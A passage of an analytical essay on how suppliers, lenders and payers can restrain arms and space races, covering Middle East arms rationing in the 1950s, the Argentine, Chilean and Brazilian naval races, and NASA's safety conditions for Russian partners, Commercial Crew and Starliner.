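Arms suppliers can also try to restrain both sides of a rivalry, but they face the same risk that someone else will sell. On 25 May 1950 the United States, Britain and France issued the Tripartite Declaration on the Middle East. They accepted that Israel and the Arab states needed some weapons for internal security and self-defence, but opposed an arms race between them. Buyers had to give assurances that they didn't plan to attack anyone. The three governments also promised to act against any violation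 of the frontiers or armistice lines.

They coordinated their sales through the Near East Arms Coordinating Committee, in which each was supposed to tell the others what it planned to sell. The committee allowed sales of modern weapons in small numbers. Britain, for instance, sold Meteor jet fighters to both Egypt and Israel in batches of roughly a dozen or fewer.

Egypt had been looking for another supplier since before the declaration. It made a deal with Czechoslovakia in 1947–48, but deliveries stopped in 1948, partly because of a United Nations arms embargo on the region. In October 1951 it signed another, asking for 200 tanks, 200 armoured vehicles and between 60 and 100 MiG jet fighters, but those weapons didn't arrive. Czechoslovakia was in the Soviet bloc, and Egypt had no real alternative to the West until the Soviet Union was ready to arm it. The committee's quiet years were therefore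 partly the result of the Soviet bloc, which was outside the committee, not yet supplying Egypt.

In February 1955 an Israeli raid on an Egyptian base in Gaza killed dozens of people and made Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, more anxious to get modern weapons. Egypt asked the United States for about $27 million worth. Washington wanted payment in dollars, which Egypt was short of, and American military aid came with a supervising mission that Nasser wouldn't accept after decades of British occupation.

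The Soviet bloc asked for neither. In September 1955 Nasser announced that Czechoslovakia would supply modern Soviet weapons worth more than $83 million, about three times what Egypt had requested from the United States, and Egypt could pay largely in cotton. For years Egypt had bought jets by the dozen. Estimates of this order differ, but they usually include about 230 tanks, around 100 MiG-15 fighters and 40 to 50 jet bombers.

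The ceiling on the conditions suppliers could impose explains the result fairly well. The three Western governments were offering Egypt fewer weapons on harder payment terms. Once another supplier was willing to deliver on better terms, Egypt had no reason to accept any Western condition. The three governments could have raised the ceiling by offering more arms, but that would have defeated the purpose of rationing them.

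### French sales to Israel

France, one of the committee's own members, was also undermining it. France had agreed to sell Israel jet fighters and light tanks before Nasser announced the Czechoslovak deal. It had been fighting a revolt in Algeria since November 1954 and blamed Egypt for helping the rebels, so it wanted Egypt to have a strong enemy. Because France had taken a side in the rivalry and wasn't selling only for profit, its partners could hardly have paid it enough to stay neutral.

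The Czechoslovak deal then gave even a neutral supplier a reason to sell to Israel. Refusing Israel's requests had helped keep the balance while both sides bought from the committee's members, but after September 1955 it would have left Israel behind. The United States still didn't want to become Israel's main supplier, but it let France send Israel a first dozen Mystère IV jet fighters that had been intended for NATO.

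France soon stopped going through the committee, and in June 1956 it secretly agreed to sell Israel 72 Mystères and well over a hundred tanks. By October Israel had about 60 Mystères. The race now moved faster than it had under rationing, and each side's purchases gave the other a reason to buy more.

Egypt's new equipment was also a reason to fight early, and some Israeli leaders, including the army's chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, wanted to strike before Egypt's forces had learned to use it. Israel invaded the Sinai Peninsula on 29 October 1956 under a secret plan with Britain and France, which had their own dispute with Nasser over his nationalisation of the Suez Canal. Within days British and French aircraft were bombing Egypt, although both governments had promised six years earlier to defend the frontiers that Israel had just crossed.

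## Lenders and shipbuilders in the South American naval races

Argentina, Chile and Brazil bought their large warships abroad, often with borrowed money, during two naval races between 1887 and 1914. The first, between Argentina and Chile, ended in a treaty that Britain helped arrange. Brazil started the second two years later, and this time foreign governments helped their own shipbuilders win the orders.

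### Ship for ship, 1887–1902

Argentina and Chile both claimed Patagonia, the southern end of the continent. Chile had beaten Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific, which left it with possibly the strongest navy in the Americas. In 1887 it set aside £3.1 million for a battleship, two cruisers and two torpedo boats, and Argentina ordered two smaller battleships the next year. Both countries then placed larger orders.

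| | Chile | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| 1887–91 | 1 battleship, 2 cruisers | 2 battleships, 2 cruisers |
| 1892–94 | 1 cruiser | 1 cruiser |
| 1895–98 | 3 cruisers, 2 of them armoured | 4 armoured cruisers |
| 1901–02 | 2 battleships, 1 cruiser | 2 armoured cruisers, and plans for 2 larger battleships |

It's often hard to tell who was responding to whom, so each government could sincerely believe that it was the one catching up. Argentina and Chile each ordered an armoured cruiser in April 1896, too close together for either order to be an obvious reply. Historians disagree about who ordered first in the last round. Lacoste, in *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)*, writes that Argentina ordered its two cruisers first and Chile's congress answered in January 1902 with secret laws that authorised £3 million for new ships. Bóveda, in *Las maniobras navales de 1902*, writes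 that Chile ordered its battleships first and Argentina replied on 23 December 1901.

In 1900 Argentina's president, Julio Roca, said that if Chile bought one ship, Argentina would buy two. Such a threat is believable only if the buyer has good credit, and Argentina's had recently been in doubt. In December 1896 Martín Rivadavia, an officer on its naval mission in Europe, had written to Roca that the government didn't plan to buy more ships and couldn't have paid for them anyway. According to Bóveda, high export earnings and easy credit from European banks soon allowed Argentina to buy two more armoured cruisers. The banks lent only a few years after Argentina's debts had nearly ruined Barings, its main London bank, in 1890.

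Chile also had trouble borrowing. *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)* (Garay, 2012) quotes a Chilean diplomat's 1898 diary, which records that the finance minister could not get a new loan in Europe. The minister instead borrowed £400,000 from the Banco de Tarapacá and called it a domestic transaction to protect Chile's credit abroad. The lenders' refusal made the race harder to pay for but didn't stop it, and Chile later drew on its gold reserve to pay for the two battleships.

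By 1901 Carlos Pellegrini, a former Argentine president, calculated that his country had spent 100 million pesos on arms. Its foreign debt at the end of 1899 was about 345 million pesos. According to Lacoste, Chile had 33 kilograms of warship per inhabitant in 1900, compared with 26 in Britain and 22 in Argentina.

Some of the spending bought no extra strength, because the Argentine and Chilean navies were competing for the same foreign specialists. Rivadavia reported that he couldn't hire former Austrian torpedo men in Trieste because they demanded the wages Chile was paying. When Argentina's first armoured cruiser arrived in 1896, more than 300 of its 573 crew were foreigners.

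### Builders who sell to both sides

The British firm Armstrong built warships for Chile, and one of its subsidiaries made the guns for the armoured cruisers that Argentina bought in Italy. A supplier to both sides gains from the race itself as well as from each sale.

Suppose every order has an 80 percent chance of provoking an order from the rival navy. One order then leads, on average, to four more (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on). A yard that expects to win a quarter of those orders can expect one further sale. It could lose as much on the first ship as it normally earns on one and still expect to break even.

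Shipyards also made it easy to respond quickly to a rival. Both countries bought cruisers that were already under construction, including some that the builder had started without a customer. A government that felt threatened could get a ship in months, whereas a new design would have taken years.

Lenders have more to fear from a long race than shipbuilders do. Each round adds to the borrowers' debts and may bring a war closer, and either could lead to a default. A shipyard that has been paid in full by delivery doesn't share this risk. Britain had both interests. Its shipbuilders profited from the orders, while its investors owned South American bonds and railways that a war would endanger.

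### The Pacts of May

The orders of 1901–02 were dangerous because Argentina and Chile would each have had the larger fleet in a different year, and so a reason to fight in that year. In May 1902 the two fleets were almost equal, with 42,840 tons of battleships and cruisers for Chile and 38,990 for Argentina. On Lacoste's figures, Argentina's new cruisers would have put it about 11,500 tons ahead in 1903, and Chile's new battleships would have put Chile about 12,000 tons ahead in 1904.

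On 28 May 1902 Argentina and Chile signed the Pacts of May in Santiago. For five years neither could acquire a warship without giving the other eighteen months' notice. The yards building Chile's two battleships had promised to finish them in the same time, so a government that received notice would have had a fair chance of matching the order. The two countries also agreed to get rid of the ships under construction. Britain bought Chile's battleships, and Japan, which was preparing for war with Russia, bought Argentina's cruisers. Argentina gave up its plans for two larger battleships. Chile partly disarmed one existing ship and Argentina two, though all three kept their main guns because Argentina had no crane that could lift its cruisers' turrets.

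Neither side wanted to give up its ships first. Garay reports that in November 1903 a Valparaíso newspaper carried a rumour that the Argentine navy minister opposed handing over the cruisers until Chile had sold its battleships. According to a later report, Argentina had offered to buy the battleships itself if Chile found no other buyer. Foreign buyers solved this problem and let both governments recover money they would otherwise have lost by ending the race.

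Sater's *May Pacts (1902)* describes rough parity between the Argentine and Chilean fleets, while Garay thinks the treaty confirmed Argentina's superiority. Chile gained a promise in return that Argentina would not intervene on the Pacific coast, which left Chile free to settle with Peru and Bolivia on its own terms. The pacts also required arbitration of future disputes, which addressed some of the reasons for buying ships.

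### How far the bankers pressed for peace

In Garay's account, Barings, which was strong in Buenos Aires, and the Rothschilds, who were strong in Santiago, joined the peace negotiations in March 1902 and had a decisive influence. They lobbied the British government to stop the ship purchases, and Argentina and Chile gave way once they had neither credit nor British support. Garay's source for the banks' entry is a 1999 history of the Argentine army, not the papers of either bank. Lacoste says that British investors had put a great deal of money into the region's railways and that British diplomats applied all the pressure they could, but doesn't cite a document for this either. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the Rothschilds' loans to Belgium, for which the contracts and some of the bank's letters survive.

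There is better support for two more modest claims, that Britain mediated and that both borrowers were running out of credit. Britain's envoy in Santiago took part in the talks that led to the treaty, and Sater also says Britain persuaded the two countries to negotiate. Roca and the American envoy in Buenos Aires, William Paine Lord, each gave the shortage of credit as the reason the race ended. After Chile borrowed £2 million for German weapons, banks reportedly refused to lend it any more until the crisis was over.

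When lenders each refuse credit because they fear a default, the effect can be much the same as that of a deliberate campaign for peace. We therefore can't tell from the credit shortage whether Barings and the Rothschilds were trying to stop the race or just protecting themselves. London also didn't have to block any ships. The British firms Armstrong and Vickers had signed contracts for Chile's battleships in February 1902, and work on the ships continued until the British navy bought them.

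The prospect of new money was at least visible at the time. Three days after the signing, The Spectator (1902) wrote that the two countries hoped "to attract a great supply of English and French capital" and start large public works. The magazine was sceptical about how long the peace would last because it thought Chile still wanted more territory. It also guessed that Washington had played a considerable part in the treaty, though it admitted that nobody had mentioned any such role. It did not mention bankers pressing for the treaty, which is slight evidence against a campaign, since a quiet one might not have reached the press.

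Earlier arbitration had made the pacts easier to reach. In 1898 the two governments submitted their southern boundary dispute to Britain, and in 1899 a commission that included an American diplomat settled another in the north. But the heaviest buying came after these steps, so arbitration can't have been enough to stop it. Lacoste also describes a political fight over the pacts inside Argentina, in a chapter of Garay Vera and Tapia Figueroa's *Las relaciones internacionales regionales de Chile hacia 1904* (2021). Estanislao Zeballos, a former foreign minister, campaigned against the pacts in the newspaper *La Prensa* and lost to supporters of the former president Bartolomé Mitre, who had more prestige.

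The most plausible account combines these causes. Argentina was short of money in 1896 and Chile in 1898, but each time the other country could keep buying ships. In 1902 both were short of money, they had an arbitrator they already trusted, and foreign navies were willing to buy the ships.

### Brazil's dreadnoughts

Brazil hadn't signed the pacts. In December 1904 its congress approved a large naval programme while coffee and rubber exports were bringing in plenty of money. Naval officers disagreed over whether to buy a few large ships or many small ones. Armstrong supported the officers who wanted large ships, and later got the order.

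Brazil first planned to buy three small battleships. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, whose main battery consisted entirely of heavy guns, and this made every older battleship out of date. Brazil scrapped the three ships that Armstrong had begun and ordered three dreadnoughts, the third to follow once the yard had launched the first. According to Erhart (2019) in *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'*, only Britain and the United States had started building such ships before Brazil did. Some British and American newspapers suspected that Brazil was buying them for a great power.

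Foreign officials disagreed about Brazil's warship orders. The British Admiralty liked export orders because they let private yards expand at almost no cost to the state. Britain's envoy in Rio de Janeiro thought the ships were an expensive vanity that would damage relations with Argentina. The United States tried to persuade Brazil to cancel them, but the Brazilian foreign minister, the Baron of Rio Branco, refused.

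Argentina left its naval agreement with Chile months before it expired. Zeballos, who was foreign minister again by 1908, proposed demanding one of Brazil's unfinished dreadnoughts and invading Rio if Brazil refused. Newspapers got hold of the plan, and the public reaction forced Zeballos to resign. Argentina then offered to buy one of the ships. When Brazil refused, the Argentine Senate approved a £14 million naval programme in December 1908.

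### Governments join the bidding

Fifteen yards in five countries competed for Argentina's two dreadnoughts. Argentina twice rejected every design and put the best ideas into its next set of requirements. The builders were furious, because each had in effect given its work to its competitors. With so many suppliers, Argentina could demand better ships at a lower price, which made it cheaper to stay in the race.

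Fore River, an American firm, made the lowest bid. Competitors accused it of quoting an unprofitable price to attract later business, which fits the example of the yard and its follow-on orders. Cheap American steel also helped. *American Hustling* (1910), a New York report in the Gisborne Times, put the cost of the two ships at £4.4 million. It also credited the commercial policy of the US secretary of state, Philander Knox, and mentioned a belief in Buenos Aires that Washington had promised to protect Argentina until the ships arrived. This may have been only a rumour, but President William Howard Taft boasted publicly that the State Department had done much to win the contract. Three years earlier, the United States had been trying to stop Brazil from buying warships.

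The contract gave Argentina an option on a third dreadnought in case Brazil went ahead with its own third ship. This made the next round of the race easier to start, since Argentina wouldn't have to find a builder and agree on a design again.

Chile postponed its naval plans after an earthquake in 1906 and a collapse in the market for nitrate, its main export, in 1907. It funded a naval programme in 1910, largely in response to Argentina. The American and German governments each sent a modern warship to Chile to impress buyers, but Chile had close ties with the British navy and chose the British shipbuilder Armstrong in July 1911. Armstrong had lost the Argentine contract to American builders, but it still benefited because Argentina's new ships gave Chile a reason to order its own.

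| Ships | Ordered or begun | Builder | Displacement per ship | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's first two | 1907 | British | 19,000 tons | Twelve 12-inch |
| Argentina's two | 1910 | American | 27,500 tons | Twelve 12-inch |
| Chile's two | 1911 | British | 28,100 tons | Ten 14-inch |
| Brazil's third | 1911 | British | 27,900 tons | Fourteen 12-inch |

Dreadnought prices rose as the ships got larger. Brazil's first dreadnoughts cost about $8.9 million each and Argentina's about $12 million, and estimates for Brazil's third were around $14.5 million.

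The ships were also late. In June 1910 the head of the Admiralty told Parliament that the two Argentine ships were due in January and April 1912, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1910). The builders finished them in December 1914 and February 1915.

Argentina decided against a third dreadnought in December 1910, and in March 1911 an Argentine envoy reached a gentlemen's agreement with Brazil that neither country would have one. Armstrong still laid down Brazil's third dreadnought six months later. Brazil sold the ship to the Ottoman Empire in December 1913, when the Brazilian economy was slowing and larger guns were making the design look dated. A naval revolt in 1910 had also turned many politicians against big ships. The First World War stopped further orders because European yards were needed for their own countries' navies. Britain bought Chile's unfinished battleships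 and returned one after the war. Erhart notes that none of the five dreadnoughts that eventually reached South America fought a foreign enemy.

### Why the second race was harder to stop

The two races make some explanations less likely, but they are too few to isolate a cause, particularly as the first influenced the second and a world war cut the second short. Neither includes a clear case of lenders who had plenty of money to lend and still insisted on restraint, so they don't show how much a determined lender could have achieved.

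Builders who profited from both sides were present in both races, so their presence can't explain the difference between the two. By the later race, governments had taken the builders' side. Chile tried and failed to buy warships from the United States around 1898, but a decade later the US government was selling battleships to Argentina. Britain pressed for peace in 1902, when war seemed close and would have hurt its trade and investments. British yards could later sell dreadnoughts to Brazil and Chile with less risk of such a war, because the two countries were on good terms. The outsiders of 1902 may have objected far more to the coming war than to the naval race.

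The number of lenders isn't a convincing explanation either. If a dominant bank could have stopped a race, the Rothschilds should have been well placed to stop the second one, since they had arranged major loans for both Brazil and Chile. *With a little help from their friends*, an article from the Rothschild Archive, reports that they privately placed £1 million of Brazil's treasury bills in 1892, when it couldn't sell bonds to the public, and issued a £3.7 million loan for it the following year. Both countries ordered dreadnoughts anyway. But a borrower with strong exports doesn't depend on any one bank the way Brazil did in 1892.

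An agreement between Argentina and Chile couldn't survive a large warship order by Brazil, the third buyer, because Argentina wasn't willing to stay behind Brazil to keep its promise to Chile. The three countries never agreed on terms. In 1908 Argentina rejected a Chilean proposal for a defensive alliance and naval limits because Argentina didn't want to include Brazil. In talks in 1911 it refused Rio Branco's suggestion of including Chile in a system of naval parity, saying that this would offend Peru. A lender or mediator would have had to restrain all three governments, and at least one always seemed to have a reason to object.

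Access to credit best fits the timing of the races. The first ended when both sides had trouble borrowing, and the second began when Brazil was rich from exports. Chile also had trouble borrowing in 1914. On 9 July, weeks before the war in Europe, its foreign minister telegraphed the Chilean envoy in Rio that the government still hadn't placed a loan to pay for its second dreadnought and that the prospects were poor. Customs revenue and the price of nitrate had fallen. The cabinet had therefore decided to ask whether Brazil and Argentina would agree to keep one dreadnought each.

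Chile would have given up a ship it was struggling to pay for, while Brazil would have lost one already in service and Argentina one that was almost finished. Argentina doesn't seem to have been ready to stop, either. Garay quotes a Chilean telegram from that May reporting that an Argentine envoy had confided that his government wanted to sell its current ships, which had turned out badly, and order better ones from England. When one competitor runs out of money and the others don't, it falls behind, gets discouraged, and has little to offer in return for their restraint. By October Brazil hadn't answered Chile's proposal.

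## Safety conditions in space programmes

Argentina and Chile had to borrow abroad for their warships, so a lender could refuse them. The United States and the Soviet Union needed no foreign lender when they raced to put people on the Moon in the 1960s, because each government paid for its own programme. NASA, the US space agency, spent about $25 billion on Apollo and, at its peak in 1966, received more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

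The US Congress could have withheld NASA's funding, but it wanted to win the race to the Moon. After President John F. Kennedy proposed a joint Moon expedition with the Soviet Union in September 1963, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a landing with any other country unless Congress consented.

Three American astronauts died in a fire during a test in January 1967, and a Soviet cosmonaut died in April when his spacecraft's parachute failed. Each country then stopped crewed flights for about a year and a half, though no outsider required it to. Both resumed in October 1968, and in December NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on only the second crewed Apollo flight, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would get there first. A government that can fund its space programme through taxes can ignore an outsider's safety conditions. Russia could not ignore such conditions in the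 1990s, and neither could the American spacecraft makers that NASA has paid since.

### What makes a condition bind

Suppose a financier pays a runner to take a precaution that costs the runner 30. If the financier pays everything in advance, the runner can keep the money, skip the precaution and save the 30. The financier therefore holds back part of the payment until the runner has taken the precaution.

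How much it must hold back depends on two further things. One is the chance that it would notice if the runner skipped the precaution, and the other is the chance that it would then really refuse to pay. If both are certain, holding back slightly more than 30 is enough. If the financier's inspectors notice only half of all omissions, it must hold back more than 60. If the runner also believes that the financier would pay anyway in one case out of three, the amount rises to 90. In general, the runner complies if

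(chance of detection) × (chance of refusal) × (money held back) > cost of the precaution

A financier can detect a breach of a safety condition only if it has a right to inspect and the condition is specific enough to check. For example, an inspector can check a requirement to land the spacecraft without a crew first, but not one that only says to build a safe spacecraft. Whether the financier then refuses to pay depends mostly on how much it would lose by refusing. A long contract with staged payments doesn't help much if the financier would lose too much by stopping it.

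### Paying Russia to limit its exports

In 1991 the Soviet space export agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen and the knowledge needed to build them. The United States objected that the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among governments to limit exports of missiles and their parts. In May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency. India wanted the engines to launch satellites, and such engines are poorly suited to weapons because they take so long to fuel.

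Russia's space programme was by then very short of money. In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell India the engines without the manufacturing technology. That September it promised to follow the regime's guidelines, at the same meeting where Russia and the United States agreed to cooperate on a space station. NASA then paid Russia $400 million, roughly $100 million a year, mainly for American astronauts' stays on the Russian station Mir and for related work. Officially the money was for services, so how much of it paid for restraint is a matter of interpretation. But the timing strongly suggests a connection, and the money helped make up for what Russia lost by changing the Indian contract.

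Russia kept the promise that was easiest to check. India received finished engines, first flew one in 2001, and didn't fly its own successfully until 2014. Russia also joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. Help for Iran's missile programme was much harder to detect, because an institute could provide it by training a few engineers or selling a small batch of special metal. The Russian government may not have known about all of it. In July 1998 the United States imposed sanctions on seven Russian organisations suspected of this kind of trade, including Glavkosmos. The last Space Shuttle had left Mir a month earlier, so Washington had none of the original payments left to withhold.

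Those payments had also tied NASA to a partner it didn't want to lose. After Mir suffered a fire and then a collision with a cargo ship in 1997, some members of Congress wanted NASA to stop sending astronauts there. NASA asked for outside safety reviews and sent the next astronaut that September.

Congress tried a stricter condition in 2000. The Iran Nonproliferation Act barred most new payments to Russia for the International Space Station unless the president could certify that Russia was working to stop such exports. After the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the United States planned to retire the remaining Shuttles, which would soon leave Russia's Soyuz spacecraft as its astronauts' only way to reach the station. The United States now needed Russia's spacecraft more than Russia needed American money, and in 2005 Congress relaxed the ban so that NASA could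 buy seats. A seat cost about $21 million in 2006 and about $84 million by 2019, according to GeekWire.

### One payer and two spacecraft

NASA's solution was the Commercial Crew Program, which began in 2010 and paid American companies to build spacecraft that NASA could hire. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing $4.2 billion for its Starliner capsule and SpaceX $2.6 billion for Crew Dragon. These figures come from *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 summary by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog. The contracts now total more than $8 billion. Each company owns its spacecraft and was to fly six operational missions after its tests.

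The prices were fixed, so a company that ran late had to absorb most of the extra cost. That gave it a reason to finish quickly and skip optional tests. NASA therefore needed safety conditions, and it had several.

NASA's most precise safety condition for its commercial crew companies was a limit of 1 in 270 on the risk of killing or permanently disabling a crew member during a 210-day mission. The Shuttle had lost two crews in 135 flights. Engineers estimate this risk by listing the ways a spacecraft can fail, assigning each a probability and combining them. Nobody can check the estimate by flying, because it would take about 800 missions without a loss to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 in 270. Even a spacecraft with a true risk of 1 in 20 per mission would have a 54 percent chance of completing 12 missions without losing a crew. In 2018 the US Government Accountability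 Office found that NASA had no consistent way of assessing whether the companies met the limit.

Other conditions were cruder and easier to enforce. SpaceX had to fly the final version of its Falcon 9 rocket seven times before putting astronauts on it. Both companies had to fly to the station without a crew and then with a test crew before NASA would certify them for regular missions. They also had to file a report on each hazard and their plan to control it. NASA could approve the plan, ask for changes, or grant a variance, which is permission to depart from one of its requirements.

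This paperwork gave NASA a right to refuse, but the reviews could be slow. In a 2016 audit, NASA OIG found that the agency aimed to finish each review within eight weeks, while the companies said that some took six months. By then a company may have built the part, and a refusal would mean an expensive redesign. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had to tell each other about waivers, because the FAA licenses commercial launches. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* recommended that the two agencies improve how they did this, and they amended their joint plan in March 2020.

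SpaceX had serious failures of its own. In April 2019 one of its capsules exploded on a test stand. That same month a failed parachute test destroyed the test sled, and the company later completed 14 tests of a new parachute design, The Gazette reported. NASA had planned to certify the first spacecraft in 2017, but it didn't put astronauts on a Crew Dragon until May 2020. It certified the system that November, and by June 2026 Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions.

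NASA could wait for SpaceX partly because it was still buying Soyuz seats. The seats were expensive and politically awkward, but without them NASA would have had no way to send Americans to the station during extra months of testing.

### The premium for Boeing

In 2016 NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287 million more than its fixed prices to reduce an expected gap in flights. It didn't give SpaceX the same opportunity, according to WMFE's *NASA Inspector General*. Several NASA officials later told auditors that an important reason for paying was to keep Boeing in the programme as a second supplier. Boeing denied threatening to leave.

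NASA's Inspector General considered much of this money unnecessary, but the office's publications give different amounts. It had questioned $187 million according to a later summary and $43 million according to the June 2026 one. The auditors estimated that a seat would cost $90 million on Starliner and $55 million on Crew Dragon.

A payment like this weakens every later safety condition, because the supplier learns that being late can bring in more money and that the buyer badly wants it to stay. The supplier then has less reason to believe that the buyer will refuse its spacecraft.

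### Starliner's test flights

Boeing's tests went badly from the start. The technical details here come mainly from NASASpaceflight (2026) and The Space Review's *We failed them*, which both cover the investigation NASA published in February 2026.

| Date | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019, no crew | A clock error put the capsule in the wrong orbit; ten thrusters failed | Boeing repeated the test at its own expense |
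| August 2021, countdown | 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut | Boeing replaced the service module |
| May 2022, no crew | Three thrusters failed | NASA approved a flight with a crew |
| June 2024, two astronauts | Helium leaked; five thrusters failed near the station | NASA kept the astronauts on the station |
| September 2024, return without crew | A crew-module thruster failed, leaving one direction of control without a backup | NASA ruled out another crewed flight until the causes are understood and fixed |

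In June 2024, five failed thrusters left the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams unable to move their capsule forward to the station. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. The investigators said that turning back might have been more dangerous.

Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might exceed their approved temperature limits. NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the heating problem. Earlier investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause of a failure or accepted the failure as unexplained.

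The investigators named three root causes. Boeing had allowed a design in which thrusters would operate outside their tested limits. NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the programme, so it knew too little about the spacecraft to judge it. NASA's programme office also wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted more risk. SpaceQ quotes the investigators as saying that the office's culture "prioritized provider success over technical rigor." NASA admitted that the goal of having two suppliers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight.

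NASA also failed to use a right to inspect. Its contract gave it limited access to data from Boeing's flight simulators, but it didn't use that access, so it never fully analysed failures that had occurred in simulation. NASA OIG attributes part of the trouble to overconfidence in Boeing, which had long experience of space flight and was using parts that had flown before. Overconfidence in a supplier also leads a buyer to inspect it too little. The wish for two suppliers is a different explanation, and both could be true.

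### Whether a second supplier made refusal easier

Suppose a payer must decide whether to allow a doubtful flight. Flying adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would do it 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10. If the payer has no other spacecraft, waiting does 15 units of harm, so it allows the flight. If it has another one, waiting does only 3, so it refuses. The argument for paying two suppliers is that having a second spacecraft makes waiting less harmful.

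But if each refusal also adds a 10 percent chance that the weaker supplier gives up, and the payer values that loss at 100, the expected loss from refusing rises from 3 to 13. The payer then again chooses to fly. A second supplier keeps the loss from refusing small only if the payer is willing to lose one of the two. The Air Force faced a similar limit in the Great Engine War, when both engine makers realised that it wouldn't drop either.

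Both halves of the example fit Starliner reasonably well. When Starliner launched in June 2024, Crew Dragon had been carrying astronauts for four years, so NASA didn't need Starliner to reach the station and could have delayed the flight without losing much. Witnesses told the investigators of a belief that the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched."

Once the thrusters had failed, the expected harm was much larger. With a 3 percent chance of disaster, it would be 30 in the example, well above the loss from refusing. NASA refused after a long argument. It sent the next Crew Dragon up with two empty seats and brought Wilmore and Williams home in March 2025, which extended an eight-day test to a stay of more than nine months. The September return shows that refusing was a good decision, because one more thruster failure would have killed anyone on board. Without Crew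 Dragon, NASA would have had to choose between Starliner and asking Russia for seats.

Even then, the argument in the meetings suggests that the refusal was weak. Some participants felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, instead of Boeing having to prove it safe. When the cause of a failure is unclear, whoever has to supply the proof will usually lose. People described yelling, and dissenters said that opposing the flight felt like pushing a rock uphill.

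Schedule pressure added to the problem. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. With launch so close, a major redesign looked like a large delay, even though the programme was already several years late. More than thirty planned launch attempts also wore people down. It is hard to say how much of this pressure came from wanting two suppliers, since a programme with a single late supplier would have faced it too, perhaps more strongly.

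NASA also took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which covers any accident that costs more than $2 million. This one cost about a hundred times that much. NASA OIG blames ambiguous rules, while the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said concern for the programme's reputation had played a part. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and Congress, thought the delay had practical effects. One of its members, the former astronaut Charlie Precourt, said an early declaration would have made it much clearer who was to decide about the crew's return.

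### Money still promised to Starliner

Replacing Starliner flights with SpaceX ones has cost NASA little so far. Bringing the SpaceX flights forward cost an extra $17 million, less than half a percent of Boeing's original contract. According to New Space Economy, Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the programme, so the fixed price did make failure expensive for Boeing. That doesn't seem to have made the spacecraft safe, perhaps because Boeing could limit its losses either by fixing the thrusters or by persuading NASA to accept them.

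In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's six operational missions to four, with options for two more, and decided that the first would carry only cargo. The Inspector General still objected that NASA had authorised Boeing flights too early, and questioned $127.9 million in payments. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists the audit's recommendations, including that NASA delay payments to Boeing until NASA had certified the spacecraft, and that it get access to companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes. NASA agreed to all the recommendations.

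On 28 September 2026 NASA announced that Starliner's cargo flight would take place in December or January and that a crew would fly by 2028. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that NASA also planned to take up the options for a fifth and sixth flight. The cargo flight will test changes meant to keep the thrusters cooler, but not a further change to the thruster valves, which will come afterwards.

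NASA plans to retire the station in 2030, which would leave Starliner about two years of regular use there. Isaacman expects demand for flights to continue after that and says the country benefits from having more than one way to orbit. He may be right, but the investigators thought that wanting more than one way to orbit had led NASA to accept too much risk. The Space Review noted the same tension.

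NASA will no longer put a crew on Starliner until it has fully qualified the thrusters. This condition is much better than the one NASA applied in 2024 because it requires a specific test whose result NASA can check. It is harder to know whether NASA would keep to the condition after another disappointing flight in 2027.

### Using competition to go faster

NASA's Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon, needs a lander to take them from their Orion capsule to the surface. In April 2021 NASA awarded the contract to SpaceX alone, for $2.89 billion, because Congress hadn't given it enough money for two suppliers. Jeff Bezos, the founder of the rival Blue Origin, then offered to waive up to $2 billion in payments if NASA would give his company a contract as well. NASA didn't accept. Blue Origin also protested to the Government Accountability Office and sued, and lost both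 times.

The offer shows how much a competitor may pay to avoid being left out of a race, even when the customer is supposed to be paying the competitor. In 2023 Blue Origin won a contract for a later mission, worth about $3.4 billion according to Particle News.

SpaceX's lander is a version of its Starship, which must refuel in orbit before it can reach the Moon. CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?* notes that NASA had expected the refuelling tests in 2025, but SpaceX moved them to 2026. In October 2025 Sean Duffy, the acting head of NASA, announced that he would reopen the contract for the first landing. NASA gave SpaceX and Blue Origin until 29 October to submit plans to go faster, and invited ideas from the rest of the industry. *Duffy to Open Up Artemis HLS Contract to Ensure U.S. Beats China* quotes NASA's stated reason, a mission to "beat China back to the Moon."

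The move put the leader at risk of losing the prize and gave the laggard a new chance to win it. In the contest models, two competitors work hardest when they are level, and both companies responded with faster plans. "They both look at this as a competition, and that's a great thing," Isaacman told an interviewer in April 2026, as BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported.

However, NASA also added a step in February 2026, when it turned Artemis III, originally planned as the first landing, into a test in Earth orbit. In *Artemis Rewritten*, Chandra (2026) describes the new mission as a test of Orion with one or both landers, with the first landing moved to Artemis IV in 2028. Astronauts will therefore practise docking close to Earth before anyone tries it near the Moon. According to jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA's Apollo-style Artemis rejig*, the reopened competition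 now covers the next three missions, so the companies have more to compete for.

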